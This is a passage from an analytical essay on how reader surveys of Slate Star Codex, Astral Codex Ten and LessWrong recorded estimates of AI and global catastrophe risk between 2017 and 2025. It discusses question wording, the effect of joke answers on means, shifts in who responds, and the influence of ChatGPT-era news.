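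That invitation doesn't mention AI risk, and neither does Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019*. In that post, Alexander warned that some of the charts showed 13,171 respondents because Google's software sometimes added 5,000. A commenter, Douglas Knight, checked the charts against the downloadable answers and found that the counts were about 1.7 times too high but the percentages were roughly right. The following year's post, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020*, comes closest to the subject, as the winner of a prize game had picked a code phrase that included a joke about paperclips, "paperklipot maximizer".

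### The 2022 question

The questionnaire for Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* included a question on the "percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100". It came near the end, just before a question about the price of Bitcoin in 2030. An earlier item was headed "Risks", but the results page doesn't show its full wording.

Alexander gave no figure for either in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2022*, but he released the answers of about 7,000 people who had agreed to share them. He didn't list the AI question among the items he removed, so anyone with the file could probably calculate the average.

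That average still couldn't be compared with the 2017 answers, since Alexander had switched from a rating to a percentage. The new question was also narrower because it covered only the destruction of humanity, and someone could worry about a much smaller catastrophe.

A few silly answers can also distort the mean of a percentage question. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 513 people gave a probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Two answered roughly 100% and one answered 69.42%, and those three answers accounted for more than half of the 0.9% mean. If 1% of ACX respondents typed 100 as a joke and everyone else averaged 5%, the mean chance of AI destroying humanity would be almost 6%, though the median would barely change.

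### The 2024 and 2025 surveys

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* consists mostly of links to the charts and data. *ACX Survey Results 2025* presents the answers Alexander found most interesting, none of which were about AI. One disappointed commenter described the 2025 survey as mainly about criminality and the homeless, with some architecture.

Alexander may have wanted to test other things. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* that he uses the surveys partly to investigate hypotheses, and past ones had covered birth order and whether mathematical interests go with a particular way of eating corn.

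The 2025 answers on crime surprised Alexander, because the comments on his posts about crime had seemed full of people demanding harsher punishment. In the survey, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. This fits the 2017 finding that frequent commenters were further right than other readers, although Alexander was relying on his impression of the comments and hadn't counted them. People who comment on his AI posts may also think differently from those who only read, so their arguments may not reflect the views of his readers as a whole.

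There is no sign of a 2026 edition. The 2025 survey stayed open until about 5 January, so a survey on the same schedule should have produced a results post early in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no survey or results post from January to about mid-April. It does list a photo-essay on a protest by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, so Alexander was still interested in AI.

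### LessWrong after 2016

The number of respondents to LessWrong's own survey fell from 3,083 in 2016 to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Screwtape, a forum member who also coordinates ACX reader meetups, then revived it. The revived survey had 186 respondents for 2022, 558 for 2023 and 279 for 2024. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape attributed the low turnout mainly to the loss of the annual habit and partly to being much less well known than Alexander. Screwtape had also chosen not to advertise the survey elsewhere.

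Nearly half of the 2022 LessWrong survey respondents (47.8%, or 88 people) had also taken that year's ACX survey, but they made up only about 1% of ACX respondents. The LessWrong results therefore depend heavily on ACX readers but are very weak evidence about ACX readers in general.

The revived surveys kept the old question about a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, so the table shows their answers converted to the chance of one happening.

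| Edition | Answers to the catastrophe question | Mean chance of catastrophe | Median chance of catastrophe | Median year for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 161 | 40.8% | 30% | 2043 |
| 2023 | 493 | 42.4% | 35% | 2040 |
| 2024 | 236 | 38.7% | 30% | 2040 |

In 2016 the mean had been about 24% and the median 20%, so respondents had become much more pessimistic. The differences between the three later editions are small enough to be due to chance.

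Some of the answers may be backwards, though, because the question still had the misleading title "Global Catastrophic Risk". Two readers pointed this out in the comments on *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), and Screwtape told one of them that the title was now reversed. Respondents may therefore have seen different titles depending on when they took the survey.

Could that confusion have produced the whole change since 2016? Suppose opinions had stayed exactly the same, with a mean of 76.3% for getting through the century safely. Anyone who answered backwards would then have averaged 23.7%. To bring the overall mean down to the 59.2% recorded in 2022, about a third of respondents would have had to make that mistake:

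(76.3 − 59.2) ÷ (76.3 − 23.7) ≈ 0.33

That seems like a lot for a group that likes to debate the wording of survey questions. The 2024 result makes it even less likely. Screwtape labelled that year's question "fixed", which presumably means it now asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe, and the mean was 38.7%, close to the two earlier figures. If the question had still asked for the chance of survival, the chance of catastrophe would have risen to 61% in one year.

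As in the earlier surveys, these figures cover every cause, and no edition from 2022 to 2024 published a separate estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Respondents did expect AI to advance quickly. The median year given for the Singularity in the 2022 survey was earlier than the first-quartile year in the 2016 survey. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when AI would do the intellectual work of human experts was 2030.

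The 2023 respondents were less sure about the next few months. On average, they gave a 56% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 (it came out in August 2025). They gave a 28% chance that by May 2024 a model as capable as GPT-4 would make things up no more often than human experts do. They also slightly disagreed, on average, that claims of an imminent end of the world are always exaggerated (a mean of 2.6, where 5 was the strongest agreement).

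Screwtape ran another edition over the winter of 2025–26. When a reader of *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) asked why it had no questions about using AI chatbots, Screwtape replied that those questions had been cut to shorten the survey. Screwtape planned to publish an analysis in late January 2026, but there don't seem to be any published results.

### Changes in who responds

A survey average can move even if no reader changes their mind. Suppose LessWrong members rate their concern about AI at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and other readers rate theirs at 2.8. If members are 20% of respondents, the overall average is 3.04. If they fall to 10%, it drops to 2.92:

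0.20 × 4.0 + 0.80 × 2.8 = 3.04

0.10 × 4.0 + 0.90 × 2.8 = 2.92

Readers would appear to have become less worried only because fewer LessWrong members took the survey. This shift in who responds can even hide a rise in worry. If everyone also became 0.1 points more worried, the two groups would average 4.1 and 2.9, but the overall average would still fall, to 3.02.

In the real ACX surveys, the LessWrong share hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. In the 2022 public data, 936 of 6,791 respondents (13.8%) identified with LessWrong, and another 42% said they "sorta" did. In 2025, 700 of 5,493 (12.7%) identified with it, and another 44% chose "sorta". With the invented 1.2-point gap in concern between members and everyone else, the fall in full members would lower average concern by about 0.01 points. A larger shift may have happened between 2017 and 2022, when the blog changed its name and moved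 to a new site.

Other changes in the readership could matter more. The share of ACX respondents with a favourable view of Donald Trump rose from 4.3% in 2024 to 7.4% in 2025, and Alexander thought winning the election had improved Trump's image. He may be right, but the increase is only about 185 people in a survey of nearly 6,000, and some of them could have been new readers who already liked Trump.

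The same problem affects the LessWrong figures. About 40% of respondents in 2022 had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, roughly ten points more than in 2016. Screwtape suspected that the smaller 2022 survey had mostly reached the forum's keenest members, and in 2011 the keener members had been more pessimistic about humanity's chances. But even if people who had read the Sequences put the chance of catastrophe 20 points higher than everyone else, a ten-point increase in their share would explain only 2 points of the 17-point rise in the average.

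The growth of AI discussion on LessWrong may have had a bigger effect, by attracting people who were already worried and putting off those who weren't. In 2023, respondents often named AI content as the best thing about the forum, and often as the worst. In 2024, about 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, which is concerned with making AI do what humans want.

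One remedy is to compare similar people across years, such as ACX readers who identify with LessWrong in 2022 and in a later survey, though the group's members would still differ between surveys. Following the same individuals would show whether their views changed, but Alexander removes email addresses from the public files, so outsiders can't easily match one year's answers to another's.

### ChatGPT and the news

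Even if the same people answered every year, their concern could rise for reasons unrelated to the blog. In January 2017, a reader who worried about superintelligent AI had quite possibly met the argument on SSC or LessWrong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people could become worried without reading Alexander, by using a chatbot or following the news. In early January 2024, for example, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The figure came from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the magazine thought might have leaned towards alarm.

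Separating the blog's influence from that of the news would require asking non-readers the same question at the same times. For example, if concern rose by 0.6 points among readers and 0.5 among non-readers, the blog could account for at most 0.1 points of the rise. Alexander's 2017 comparison with paid online workers could have started such a series if he had repeated it.

The two groups would need to be fairly similar, and this readership is hard to match. In 2020 a commenter found that 26% of SSC respondents favoured Andrew Yang for the Democratic presidential nomination, compared with 4% in national polls. People that unusual may also react differently to AI news, and a new chatbot could alarm them more than it alarms other people because they have read about the danger for years.

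Screwtape ran the "2022" LessWrong survey in February 2023, after ChatGPT was out. The last large survey had been in 2016, so the rise in pessimism could have happened at any point in those seven years. Screwtape thought people now expected the Singularity sooner because of AI progress: in 2016, the previous five years had brought few dramatic public advances, whereas by 2023 the previous five years felt like "a wild ride".

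But the average estimates of catastrophe then stayed about level from February 2023 to the end of 2024, even though AI kept improving and stayed in the news. This suggests that not every advance made these respondents more pessimistic. Perhaps people who already expected rapid progress saw little reason to change their estimates when it came.
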